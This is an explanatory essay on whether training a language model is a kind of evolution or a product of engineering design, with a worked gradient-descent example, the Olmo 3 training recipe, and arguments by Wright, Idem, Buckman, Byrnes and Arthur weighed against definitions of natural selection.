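# Is training a language model a kind of evolution, or do its designers deserve the credit?

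## What happens when a language model is trained, and what do people decide?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It acquires its abilities through a long automatic process called training. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *The God Test*, argues that training is a form of evolution and that the models "take shape by a kind of natural selection". A reviewer on the blog Finite Ape, in an essay also titled *The God Test* (2026), replied that Wright gives too much credit to training and too little to the architecture, the objective and the research behind them.

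Natural selection changes a population when its members inherit different traits and some of those traits help them survive and reproduce. If faster hares escape foxes more often and pass their speed to their young, later generations run faster, although nobody was aiming for speed. In artificial selection, or breeding, people choose the parents of the next generation, and the traits they favour become more common. A breeder who wants short-legged dogs mates the shortest-legged ones in each generation and doesn't need to know which genes make legs short.

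Whether training resembles either process depends on what happens inside a training run.

### One training step

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying simple fixed functions in successive layers. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Its architecture specifies which numbers are combined, in what order, and through which functions. Most current language models use the transformer, an architecture whose layers let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. Training changes the parameters but not the architecture.

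Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a network is predicting the word after "The ship sailed into the", and there are only three possible next words. It gives "night" a probability of 0.5, "harbour" 0.3 and "wind" 0.2. In the training text, the next word is "harbour". Training requires a measure of how bad this prediction was, which engineers call the loss, or the objective. For next-token prediction, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word. Here it is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If the network had given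 "harbour" a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero.

The next task is to find out how the loss would respond to a small change in each score. If the three scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the second word is correct, the loss works out as

ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃) − z₂.

The derivative of the first term with respect to any score is that word's predicted probability, and the second term subtracts 1 for the correct word only. The gradient, the list of these derivatives, is therefore (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so it lowers the first and third scores, which are too high, and raises the second, which is too low. A step of size 1 gives the following result:

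| Next word | Probability before | Gradient on the score | Change in the score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| harbour (correct) | 0.30 | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0.56 |
| wind | 0.20 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.15 |

The loss falls from 1.20 to about 0.57.

The example is simplified, because training cannot change the scores directly. The network computes them afresh each time, so training has to change the parameters that produce them. Backpropagation finds the gradient for each parameter by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first. Suppose that one number in the second-to-last layer has the value 2 and feeds into the three scores through weights of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3. A small increase in the weight of 0.4 raises the score of "harbour" by twice as much, so the gradient on that weight is −0.7 × 2, or −1.4, and the step will increase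 the weight. The inner number affects the loss through all three scores, so its gradient is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.3), or −0.29. Backpropagation uses this −0.29 to calculate gradients for the layer below in the same way. One backward pass gives the gradients of all the parameters.

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott compares the parameters to the knobs that set a shower's temperature. The error signal determines which way and how far each knob turns.

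### The phases of a training run

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a training run from start to finish. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) surveys what developers disclosed about pretraining for 41 model releases. Of these, 27 were "open-weight", meaning the developer published the finished parameters. None of the 27 included a breakdown of the training data by subject, data that others could reconstruct, or the training code. The other 14 were fully open, and all of them included the code and replicable data.

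Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, is a fully open model of this kind. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They also released the data, the code and snapshots of the parameters from every stage of training. Leading commercial models may differ from Olmo 3 in ways that nobody outside the companies can check.

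Pretraining comes first and takes most of the training time. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, using the cross-entropy loss from the worked example. Nobody has to label this text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token. Each step used the average gradient over about 8 million tokens, which works out to nearly 700,000 steps. Pretraining took about 45 days, most of them on 1,024 graphics processors.

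The Olmo team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a phase they call midtraining. Much of it was mathematics problems, code and questions with answers that other language models had written or rewritten. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this phase added less than 2 per cent to the number of tokens, yet the model's combined mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Some of that gain may have come from training for longer rather than from the new data. To separate the two effects, the team ran short trials in which half the tokens came from a candidate dataset, and compared many of them with trials of equal length on web text alone. When the candidate dataset was multiple-choice questions that a language model had made from Reddit discussions, the model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than it did with web text alone.

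A third phase used long documents to increase the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000. This lowered the larger model's mathematics score from 69.7 to 61.4.

At this point the developers have a base model, which continues text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. Three further phases turned it into Olmo 3 Think, the version that works through a problem before it answers:

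- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts with good responses. For Olmo 3 Think these included long passages of written-out reasoning.
- Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.
- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own responses, scores them, and changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Many of the scores came from automatic checks, for instance on whether a mathematical answer is correct.

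The initial reinforcement learning run took about five days. After the first release, the team continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 processors. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its score on AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of general chat, fell by about 5 points.

Gradient descent updates the model's parameters in all six phases, with different data and, in the last two, a different objective. In a few places, the team also averaged the parameters of parallel runs or successive snapshots, which is a separate operation. Ettinger and colleagues point out that other developers of open reasoning models have often skipped one or two of the last three phases. However, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents the same six phases for a model with a rather different architecture, in which each token passes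 through only 2.8 billion of the 16 billion parameters.

The whole Olmo run took about 56 days, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. They warn that this figure covers applying their best recipe but not the research that produced it, most of which they did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The figure therefore includes very little of the work that the reviewer wants credited.

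### What the developers chose

The main settings for the 32-billion-parameter model are these.

| Decision | Setting in Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer with 64 layers; in three layers out of four, each position draws on a window of only 4,096 tokens |
| Size | 32 billion parameters, with 5,120 numbers standing for each token inside the network |
| Tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) | Carried over from Olmo 2, an adaptation of OpenAI's cl100k |
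| Pretraining data | 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% code, 2.6% mathematical web pages, 0.9% papers with their mathematical notation, 0.04% encyclopedias and textbooks |
| Pretraining objective | Cross-entropy on the next token, plus a very small penalty that keeps the scores from drifting |
| Optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes) | Among its settings, a cap of 1.0 on the overall size of the gradient |
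| Learning-rate schedule (the size of the steps over time) | A rise over 2,000 steps to 0.0006, then a gradual decline to about 0.00006 |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | Scores for responses in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat |

Many of these decisions were made before the Olmo 3 project began. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017, and the Olmo team kept most of the settings from its previous model. If the designers deserve the credit, much of it belongs to people who never worked on Olmo 3.

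The team made many decisions about the data. They started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for problems such as spam, adult content, repetition and languages other than English removed 84.6 per cent of them, and removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. A classifier then gave each document a quality score. It was trained on examples that the team picked, including chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. The highest-scoring documents could appear in the final mixture up to seven times, while many of the lowest-scoring ones were left out.

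The team found the proportions, including the 76.1 per cent figure, by experiment rather than choosing them directly. They trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and measured how well they predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. They then fitted a statistical model to the results and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance, subject to a limit on how often any source could be repeated. When the team used test questions that emphasised coding, the search produced a mixture that favoured coding, and the same happened with mathematics and general question answering.

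So the word "chose" in the table covers two kinds of decision. The team picked the number of layers directly. For the data mixture, they picked the tests, the search method and the limits, and a calculation produced the percentages. It seems fair to count both as human decisions, but the second kind is somewhat like training, where a calculation also produces the parameters' values.

### What nobody set by hand

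The parameter values are the only large item missing from the table. A random number generator sets them before the first training step, and gradient descent then changes them. No one would know which values to enter by hand, and typing in 32 billion of them at one per second would take a person about a thousand years.

Once training ends, engineers can read the value of every parameter, and they know the exact operations that turn an input into a prediction. According to Trott, researchers still cannot say in advance which abilities will develop as a by-product of learning to predict text, and when an ability does appear, they often cannot tell which parameters are responsible for it. One of his examples is the induction circuit, which researchers have found in a number of language models. It detects that the current token occurred earlier in the text and predicts whatever followed it the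 first time. No designer put it there, and researchers had to study trained models to discover it.

Trott compares the engineers to gardeners, who control the soil, the seeds and the water but not the growth itself. He has reservations about the comparison, mainly because it leaves unclear what exactly is unknown and why. It is also weak on the question of credit, because a plant's growth depends on weather and on genes that the gardener did not write, whereas a training run is a calculation whose inputs the engineers supply. Repeating the run with the same architecture, objective, optimiser, random starting values and data in the same order should produce the same parameters, apart from small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. The engineers fixed everything that determines the parameters, but they could not foresee the resulting values and had not written most of the training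 text.

Neither side disputes that training produced the values. The reviewer grants Wright's point that nobody picked them by hand, at least for the numbers that represent words.

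## Who credits evolution, who credits the engineers, and why?

Wright and his reviewer disagree about what kind of process training is and how much of the finished model it accounts for. A few linguists and machine-learning researchers have argued over both questions, mostly for other purposes.

### Training as trial and error

In *The God Test*, Wright argues that training a language model and natural selection are at some level the same process. Both produce working machinery that nobody designed. In 1983, while researching an article on AI, Wright assumed that a machine could use language well only if people built the meanings of words into it. His article described a network, proposed by the researcher Jerome Feldman, for interpreting sentences such as "John threw a ball for charity". A programmer who knew that "throw" can mean either "hurl" or "host" would set up a unit for each sense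 and adjust its links to other words. Today's language models learn to handle the meanings of words without such help.

He explained the mechanism most fully in a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. His argument has three premises, though he leaves the third mostly unstated:

1. Natural selection works by trial and error. If a mutation strengthens certain connections between neurons, and people with the stronger connections are more likely to survive and reproduce, later generations tend to keep them.
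2. Training works by trial and error too. The model predicts the next word. If it does badly, the strengths of some connections change and it tries again, and the weights that lead to good predictions stay.
3. A process that keeps what works through trial and error is a kind of natural selection, even if its variations are not random.
4. Therefore, training is a kind of natural selection, and language models are products of evolution.

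Wright needs the third premise because he concedes that variation arises differently in the two cases. Genetic mutations are random in that they do not tend towards what an animal needs. Backpropagation, he says, gives the changes in a network a better-than-random chance of helping. He compares this to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, an early nineteenth-century French naturalist, who thought that animals pass on improvements they acquire during their lives, so that giraffes have long necks because their ancestors stretched for high branches. Anyone who thinks that natural selection requires undirected variation will reject the third premise.

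The concession is less visible in the book's fourth chapter. In a passage the Finite Ape review quotes from an advance copy, Wright describes training as alternating between prediction and mutation, with larger changes after larger errors.

Wright also points to what training produces. A child can learn the local language in a few years because natural selection has equipped the brain for language, including some way of representing what words mean. A network starts with random parameters and no such equipment, but by the end of training it has both the equipment and the language. Wright concludes that training compresses a stretch of human evolution, as well as a stretch of childhood, into a few months. In Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 interview, he called training at least as much a process of evolution as of learning. He added that "recapitulates" was in a way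 misleading, because models do not use exactly the same mechanisms as brains.

This argument is about the job training does. It would hold even if training did it by a method quite unlike natural selection, so it can't replace the argument about trial and error.

In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, an excerpt from the book, Wright (2026) argues that nobody designed the result. His evidence is that researchers were surprised by the models' skills in writing computer code, reasoning step by step, and working out what other people think and feel. On the last of these, he cites the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who gave language models classic test questions about what people in short stories know or believe. GPT-3, released in 2020, answered 40 per cent correctly, and GPT-4 answered 95 per cent. Wright says that engineers refined skills such as coding only after those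 skills had emerged as a by-product of training. He concludes that the technology "in certain important senses, designs itself".

Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the podcast Sinica, summarised Wright's position as "we evolved large language models rather than engineered them". This slightly overstates the position in Wright's book, which credits people with inventing the transformer and the idea of representing words as lists of numbers.

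Wright also uses "evolution" for two larger processes: competition among finished models, in which customers favour some and abandon others, and the history of technology and culture as a whole. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, that AI extends biological evolution in the second sense. Both claims could be true even if nothing inside a training run resembled natural selection.

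### Evolution instead of learning

Wright accepts "learning" as an accurate, if incomplete, word for training. In *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro (2026) want to abandon it. Their reason comes from a dispute about how children acquire grammar. Dutch speakers shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *das* in *dat is goed* ("that is good"), but not in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). No parent explains this rule, and the speech children hear seems to contain too little evidence for them to work it out. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the kinds of language they can acquire.

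Language models now follow many rules of this kind, and some researchers have concluded that learning is enough and that Chomsky was wrong. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that the models did not learn their grammar. They rely on a classification by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sorted creatures by how they come to behave effectively:

- Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour that natural selection has shaped. A spider builds a good web without having practised, and only its descendants can build a better one.
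- Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat those that bring rewards. A rat learning a maze is an example.
- Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try actions in their imagination first, so that a bad idea costs them nothing.
- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that they get from others, above all language.

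Human beings belong in the last group. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro place language models in the first, as follows:

1. Evolution is blind variation and selection by an environment, operating on populations across generations.
2. Training has a counterpart for each part of this. The random starting values and the small change at each gradient step provide variation. Human text is the environment. Prediction error provides the selection pressure, and a model "survives" if it predicts well. Each update is a very short generation.
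3. A model in training is not an agent that acts and receives rewards, and it does not contemplate future states, so it is neither a Skinnerian nor a Popperian creature.
4. Therefore, language models are Darwinian creatures, and their success tells us nothing about whether children learn grammar or are born with part of it.

The argument depends on the second premise, especially on what counts as a population. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro treat the space of all possible parameter values as the population. The model occupies one point in that space at a time, so nearly all members of this population never exist. Their definition also requires variation to be blind, yet they count steps that follow the gradient as mutations. Wright avoids this problem because his definition is looser.

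They also claim that a model goes through more "generations" than have occurred in the history of life. But bacteria that divide once a day would need only about 1,900 years to match the number of pretraining steps in the larger Olmo 3 model.

The third premise fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, because in reinforcement learning a model does produce answers and changes according to their scores. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro treat training on human ratings as an additional selection pressure and compare it to sexual selection, in which animals' choice of mates determines which traits spread.

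They also give some credit to human engineers, who they say designed the model's "digital genome". This consists of the transformer, which favours some ways of relating words over others, the tokenizer, which fixes the size of the pieces, and the objective, which determines which aspects of language the model has to capture. In their account, these choices narrow the range of possible solutions much as universal grammar narrows the range of possible languages. "Genome" is an unusual word for them, because natural selection changes a species' genome, whereas these choices stay the same throughout a training run. A reader could accept their whole argument and still agree with Wright's reviewer that the architecture deserves more credit.

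The two linguists suggest ways to check how similar the models' grammar is to ours. One is to teach a trained model two new languages, a real one and an invented one that breaks the rules of universal grammar. If the model has evolved something like universal grammar, it should learn the real language from relatively little data and struggle with the invented one, as people do. Another is to ask for judgements on constructions so rare that they probably don't occur in any collection of text. These experiments could show whether models and people have ended up with similar grammars, but not whether evolution rather than learning was responsible, because learning might produce the same similarity.

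The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, also thinks that "learning" is the wrong comparison, but he has no stake in the dispute about grammar. He wants to explain why training looks so unlike the way people learn. His alternative involves in-context learning, which is a finished model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. His argument can be put like this:

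1. Training by gradient descent differs from human learning in several ways. It happens in a separate phase before use, needs far more text than a person ever reads, takes many examples to add a skill, and can wipe out old skills while adding new ones.
2. These differences disappear if we compare gradient descent with human evolution, and in-context learning with human learning. Evolution was also slow, drew on an immense amount of experience and could lose old abilities. A finished model, like a person, can pick up a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples.
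3. The analogy that removes these differences is the better one.
4. Therefore, gradient descent corresponds to evolution, the parameters correspond to DNA, and learning happens when people use the finished model.

Much of the argument depends on the third premise. Two processes can work differently even if both are slow, data-intensive and prone to forgetting. Buckman's separate, mathematical reason is that, under certain assumptions, evolution changes traits in the direction of the gradient of fitness. He doesn't claim that the analogy is perfect, and he expects something better to replace it.

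He also raises two objections himself. The largest models have more parameters than human DNA could account for, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. He suggests that the parameters may hold more information than DNA does. Wright's version accounts for this better, since Wright thinks that training plays the role of both evolution and childhood.

Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, makes a more modest comparison. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on random samples of the data. On this view, researchers who want to understand why a model has a certain structure should look at how that structure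 developed during training. That advice could be good whether or not training involves selection.

### Engineers as the designers

The author of the Finite Ape review is Berk Idem. According to Finite Ape's *Voice Profile*, he is an economist with a doctorate in game theory who works in machine learning and language processing. He has read Wright for about fifteen years and is surprised to find himself on what he calls the "intelligent design" side of a debate. His case against Wright combines a claim about evolution with a claim about credit:

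1. Natural selection, by definition, selects only among variants that actually exist in a population.
2. Ordinary training has no such population. The gradient gives the direction of change, and the parameters move that way.
3. Therefore, training is optimisation and not evolution.
4. People built the architecture and the objective on purpose, after decades of research and with a fairly clear idea of what they were doing. Given those choices and the data, the models learned more or less what they were going to learn.
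5. Therefore, Wright gives training too much of the credit and its designers too little.

Idem writes that training a model by natural selection would require waiting for language models to have children, for one child to be slightly better at prediction by chance, and for its descendants to spread over many generations. He adds that DNA is a string of letters from a four-letter alphabet, which mutations change in discrete steps, while training adjusts parameters that can vary almost continuously. If we called every kind of gradual change evolution, he says, everything would evolve and the word would be useless.

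Idem also objects that Wright's account of training is Lamarckian rather than Darwinian. Wright said much the same to Mounk. Idem and Wright agree here about the mechanism and disagree only about whether to call it "natural selection".

Idem could be right that training is not evolution and still be wrong about credit, because a process other than natural selection can do most of the designing. Conversely, a dog breeder may deserve credit for a breed even though selection produced it. The conclusion about credit depends on the fourth premise, that what the models learned followed from what people had deliberately built.

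Idem's most detailed support for that premise comes from computer vision. Networks trained on photographs develop filters that detect edges at particular angles, and some cells in the brain's visual cortex do the same. Wright quotes the chatbot Claude comparing this to evolution arriving at the same solution several times. Idem replies that the engineers had copied the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied these cells in the mid-twentieth century, and their work influenced Kunihiko Fukushima's artificial networks and then those of Yann LeCun. LeCun's convolutional networks apply the same small filters to every part of an image, so their first layers tend to detect small features that recur across images, and edges are among the most common.

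Idem grants that researchers worked out what the filters did only after training, but he still considers the outcome predictable from the design and the statistics of natural images. Even if it was, a result can follow from a design without the designer having expected it. Idem's premise is more convincing for edge filters, where engineers were imitating a known system, than it would be for an ability no one had in mind.

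Idem thinks programming is no exception, although Wright counts it among the skills that nobody initially tried to give the models. Idem says GPT-3's training text contained perhaps millions of lines of code, so a model that couldn't write code would have been bad at its training task. By mid-2021 programmers could use GitHub Copilot, a version of GPT-3 with further training in code, and he says every major developer has since deliberately trained its models to code. He makes a similar case about word meanings, which researchers had been trying to represent as lists of numbers since the 1950s.

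Idem accepts that adjusting models to please users can resemble artificial selection, but he thinks it is too early for this to have had much effect. His broader complaint is that talk of evolution makes language models seem more mysterious and frightening than they are, and he believes much of Wright's case for slowing AI down relies on that mystery and fear. If he is right about the effect on readers, that is a reason to use the analogy carefully, but not evidence that it is false.

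Five years before Wright's book, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a different biological comparison. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes 2021) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI that could handle every kind of intellectual task at a human level. Byrnes takes the example of a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. The code that engineers write corresponds to the human genome, training corresponds to what a person learns within a lifetime, and the trained program corresponds to an adult. In this comparison, the engineers do what evolution did for us, and Byrnes calls the result "intelligent design, not evolution".

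He is careful to define the view that he rejects. It holds that an automatic search, such as gradient descent, finds the trained model; that the search does most of the real design work; and that the trained model is intelligent by itself, with no further help from the search. Byrnes thinks that AGI could fit any two of these conditions but probably not all three. Part of his case is an argument about learning algorithms, the procedures by which a system improves with experience:

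1. An AGI will have to be a learning algorithm. For example, it should understand a subject better after reading a book about it.
2. People have directly invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm. Automatic searches have at most adjusted a few of their settings.
3. Automatic search is a good way to create algorithms that are cheap to run and too complicated for people to write, such as those that recognise objects in photographs. It is a bad way to create learning algorithms, which are expensive to run and work by simple principles.
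4. Therefore, people will probably design the learning algorithm of an AGI themselves.

He finds the same pattern in older technology. Engineers who wanted to build a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics rather than running an automatic search through generations of body plans.

Byrnes acknowledges a possible exception to the second premise. In a sense, GPT-3 "learns" things in its earlier layers and applies them in later ones, and an automatic search produced this ability. He sets the case aside because he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. But it is closely related to the in-context learning that Buckman treats as the counterpart of human learning. Training looks like a childhood, as Byrnes has it, if in-context learning is a minor feature of language models, but more like the evolution of a species that can learn if it is the main way they learn.

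Byrnes's third premise also supports Idem less than his conclusion might suggest. Byrnes credits people with inventing the learning algorithm, but he leaves it to the algorithm to build an image classifier, because the details are too complicated for people to write. The knowledge of language in a model's parameters seems similarly complicated. So he can give engineers the role of evolution and still hold that training produces most of what a particular model knows.

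### What each author counts as the genome

The authors apply the same biological words to different parts of a language model. Where an author does not name a counterpart directly, the table shows the nearest one the argument implies, or shows that there is none.

| Author | Genome | Organism | Generation | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | None named; mutations change the connection strengths | The model in training | One round of prediction and adjustment | Success at predicting the next word |
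| Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro | The architecture, tokenizer and objective | The model with its current parameter values | One update of the parameters | Prediction error on human text |
| Buckman | The parameters | The model during one session of use | None named; a training step by implication | None named; the training objective by implication |
| Idem | None; he contrasts DNA with parameters | None; models do not have children | None in ordinary training | None in ordinary training; the gradient gives a direction |
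| Byrnes | The code for training and running the model | The agent that learns during training | None | None; engineers take evolution's place |

Some of the disagreement comes from what each writer means by "genome". Byrnes, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use the word for things that engineers write or choose, so they would have to say that people wrote the genome of Olmo 3. Buckman would have to disagree, because he means the parameters, which gradient descent sets. Their answers would differ even if they agreed on every fact about how the Allen Institute built the model. A shared vocabulary would remove that part of the disagreement, but Wright and Idem would still differ over whether keeping what works is enough for natural selection, and over how much of what a model learns was settled before training began.

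## Does gradient descent select among variants?

Idem says that ordinary training has no population and so cannot be natural selection. Wright says that training keeps what works, and that this is enough to count as natural selection. Biologists and philosophers argued about what counts as selection long before language models existed, and some of their definitions are precise enough that we can check whether a pretraining run meets them.

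### Lewontin's three conditions

The best-known definition comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who published it in 1970. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes it in full. In short, a population evolves by natural selection if it meets three conditions:

1. Variation: its members differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: members with some traits survive and reproduce at higher rates than members with others.
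3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

*Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019) quotes Lewontin as writing that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules before the origin of life to whole ecosystems. These conditions don't mention DNA, so Idem's contrast between the four letters of DNA and the nearly continuous parameters of a network doesn't settle whether training is a kind of evolution.

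A developer could train a network in a way that meets all three conditions. She would make a thousand copies of it, change the parameters of each copy slightly at random, and have them all predict the same text. Then she would delete the worst nine hundred and make ten copies of each survivor for the next round.

Pretraining by gradient descent keeps one set of parameters at a time, and each step replaces it with a new one. The computer has no rival sets to compare or discard. Something like heredity does hold, because each step is small and leaves the parameters close to what they were. But there is no population whose members could vary or reproduce at different rates.

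If we treat the successive versions of the model as a population spread out over time, its members do differ from one another. But each version has exactly one successor, whether it predicts well or badly, so the second condition still fails. The merely possible parameter values that van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro count as a population cannot leave any offspring.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith stated the conditions more exactly, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adopts his version. It requires offspring to retain their parents' variation "without developmental bias", meaning that they must not differ from their parents systematically in one direction. Otherwise, a population could change a great deal without selection.

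Suppose two hares run at a speed of 10 and two at 14, so the average is 12. If each slow hare has one leveret, each fast hare has three, and every leveret runs as fast as its parent, the next generation's average is 13. If instead every hare has two leverets, and each leveret runs faster than its parent by 1, the average is also 13, even though the fast hares had no reproductive advantage.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two causes. If z is a parent's trait, w its number of offspring, w̄ the average number of offspring, and Δz the difference between a parent and its offspring, then

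change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term, the effect of selection, measures whether parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term is the effect of biased inheritance. The terms are 1 and 0 in the first case and 0 and 1 in the second. A training run treated as a population has one parent and one offspring at each step. With a single parent, the covariance in the first term is always zero, so by this accounting gradient descent involves no selection and all the change comes from the second term.

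### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell offered a looser scheme, blind variation and selective retention, which he intended to cover every process that produces knowledge. Such a process generates variants without advance information about which will succeed, then keeps the successful ones.

Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, retell Campbell's example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism. When blocked by an obstacle, the paramecium tries one direction after another until it finds a clear one, then keeps going that way. This search involves no rivals or offspring. If Campbell's scheme is the right test, Idem's point about the missing population no longer counts against Wright.

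It is still hard to call gradient descent "blind". A search can be blind without being random. A paramecium that tried each direction in clockwise order would be blind, because the order has nothing to do with where the gap is. But in the worked example of a training step, the calculation showed that raising the score of "harbour" would lower the loss before any parameter had changed. A paramecium that worked this way would sense where the obstacle ended and turn straight towards the gap.

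Training doesn't retain changes selectively either, although Wright describes it as keeping what works. After a step of ordinary gradient descent, the computer goes on to the next batch of text. It doesn't test the new parameters on the previous batch and restore the old ones if they do worse. A step that harmed the model stays until later steps happen to undo it.

A training procedure would fit Campbell's scheme if it changed a single network's parameters at random and accepted or rejected each change according to its effect on the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that, for very small changes, such a procedure follows gradient descent on average. But gradient descent follows that path without rejecting any changes, so the result does not show that it selects among variants.

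Nielson and Elton include gradient descent by dropping the requirement that variation be "blind". Their process starts with a problem, produces possible solutions by any means, measures how good they are, keeps the better ones over time, and repeats. They describe deep learning as two such processes, one inside the other. In the outer one, engineers compare variants by trying different settings, such as the size of the steps. In the inner one, the computer uses the slope of the loss to try to move to better weights. The inner process fits their description only loosely, because the computer does not choose between the new weights and the old.

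Their definition is also very broad. It covers every search algorithm, including those that find the shortest route on a map or look ahead in chess. Nielson and Elton exclude fitting a straight line to data when a computer finds the best line directly by solving a set of equations. If the computer approaches the line step by step with gradient descent, they count the process as evolutionary. So they roughly distinguish searching for an answer from calculating it directly. Under this definition, Wright can call training a language model evolution, but a route planner's search for a route is evolution too.

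Campbell thought that processes of variation and retention could form a hierarchy, with one driving another, so selection may have occurred in the search for a training method. Researchers may have arrived at backpropagation by trying many methods and keeping the one that worked. If so, backpropagation is a product of selection, although a training run that uses it involves none.

### Selection with a population of one

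Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, makes the most careful case for counting gradient descent as selection. He wants to explain how some systems come to look adapted even though they have no ordinary population. One of his examples is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen whose trees are clones growing from a shared root system. He uses the term "cumulative selection", which he takes from the philosopher Karen Neander, and defines it by three conditions:

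1. The system's features vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the system last longer than others.
3. How long the current state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

A change that makes the system more stable lasts longer before another change replaces it, so over time the system tends to end up in states that last. The third condition ensures that each change builds on earlier ones. Arthur shows that if the system is a breeding population, his conditions reduce to Lewontin's.

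He illustrates the idea with a combination lock, adapting an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and only one combination is correct. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second and starts afresh each time should expect to need 26²³ attempts, or about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search becomes far shorter. When the letters have to come right in order, from left to right, the expected number of spins is

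L/p − (L − 1),

where L is the number of wheels and p the chance that a spin gives the right letter. With L = 23 and p = 1/26, this is 576 spins, or just under ten minutes. If the letters can come right in any order, it takes only about a minute and a half. There is a single lock throughout, and it never reproduces.

Arthur lists eight processes that meet his conditions and seven that do not. The table shows four of each.

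| Process | What varies | Source of variation | Why some states last longer | What links each state to the last | Cumulative selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Traits in a population | Mutation and recombination | Environment | Reproduction | Yes |
| Search that keeps correct guesses | Letters or numbers | Random guesses at the rest | Match to the target | Correct guesses stay fixed | Yes |
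| Growth of Pando | Positions of the trees | New shoots | Environment | New trees grow near old ones | Yes |
| Migration into an ecosystem | Species and their interactions | Arrival of migrants | Resilience to disturbance | Reproduction and recycling | Yes |
| Random search | Letters or numbers | Random guesses | Match to the target | Nothing | No |
| Beads falling through a sieve | Sizes of the beads | None | Size of the mesh | Survival | No |
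| Genetic drift | Genes in a population | Neutral mutations | No state has an advantage | Reproduction | No |
| Life of one organism | Genes | None | Environment | Survival | No |

Neural networks appear in neither of his lists, but he argues for including them in the text:

1. Stochastic gradient descent changes the parameters at every step, and the random choice of training examples makes the changes partly random.
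2. Parameters far from the best values produce large gradients and change quickly. Parameters close to the best values produce small gradients and change slowly, so good states last longer.
3. The learning rate is small, so each state resembles the one before.
4. Therefore, stochastic gradient descent performs cumulative selection on the parameters.

The worked example illustrates his second premise. Before the step, the gradient on the score of "harbour" had a size of 0.7. After the step improved the prediction, the size was 0.44, so the next step of the same kind would be smaller.

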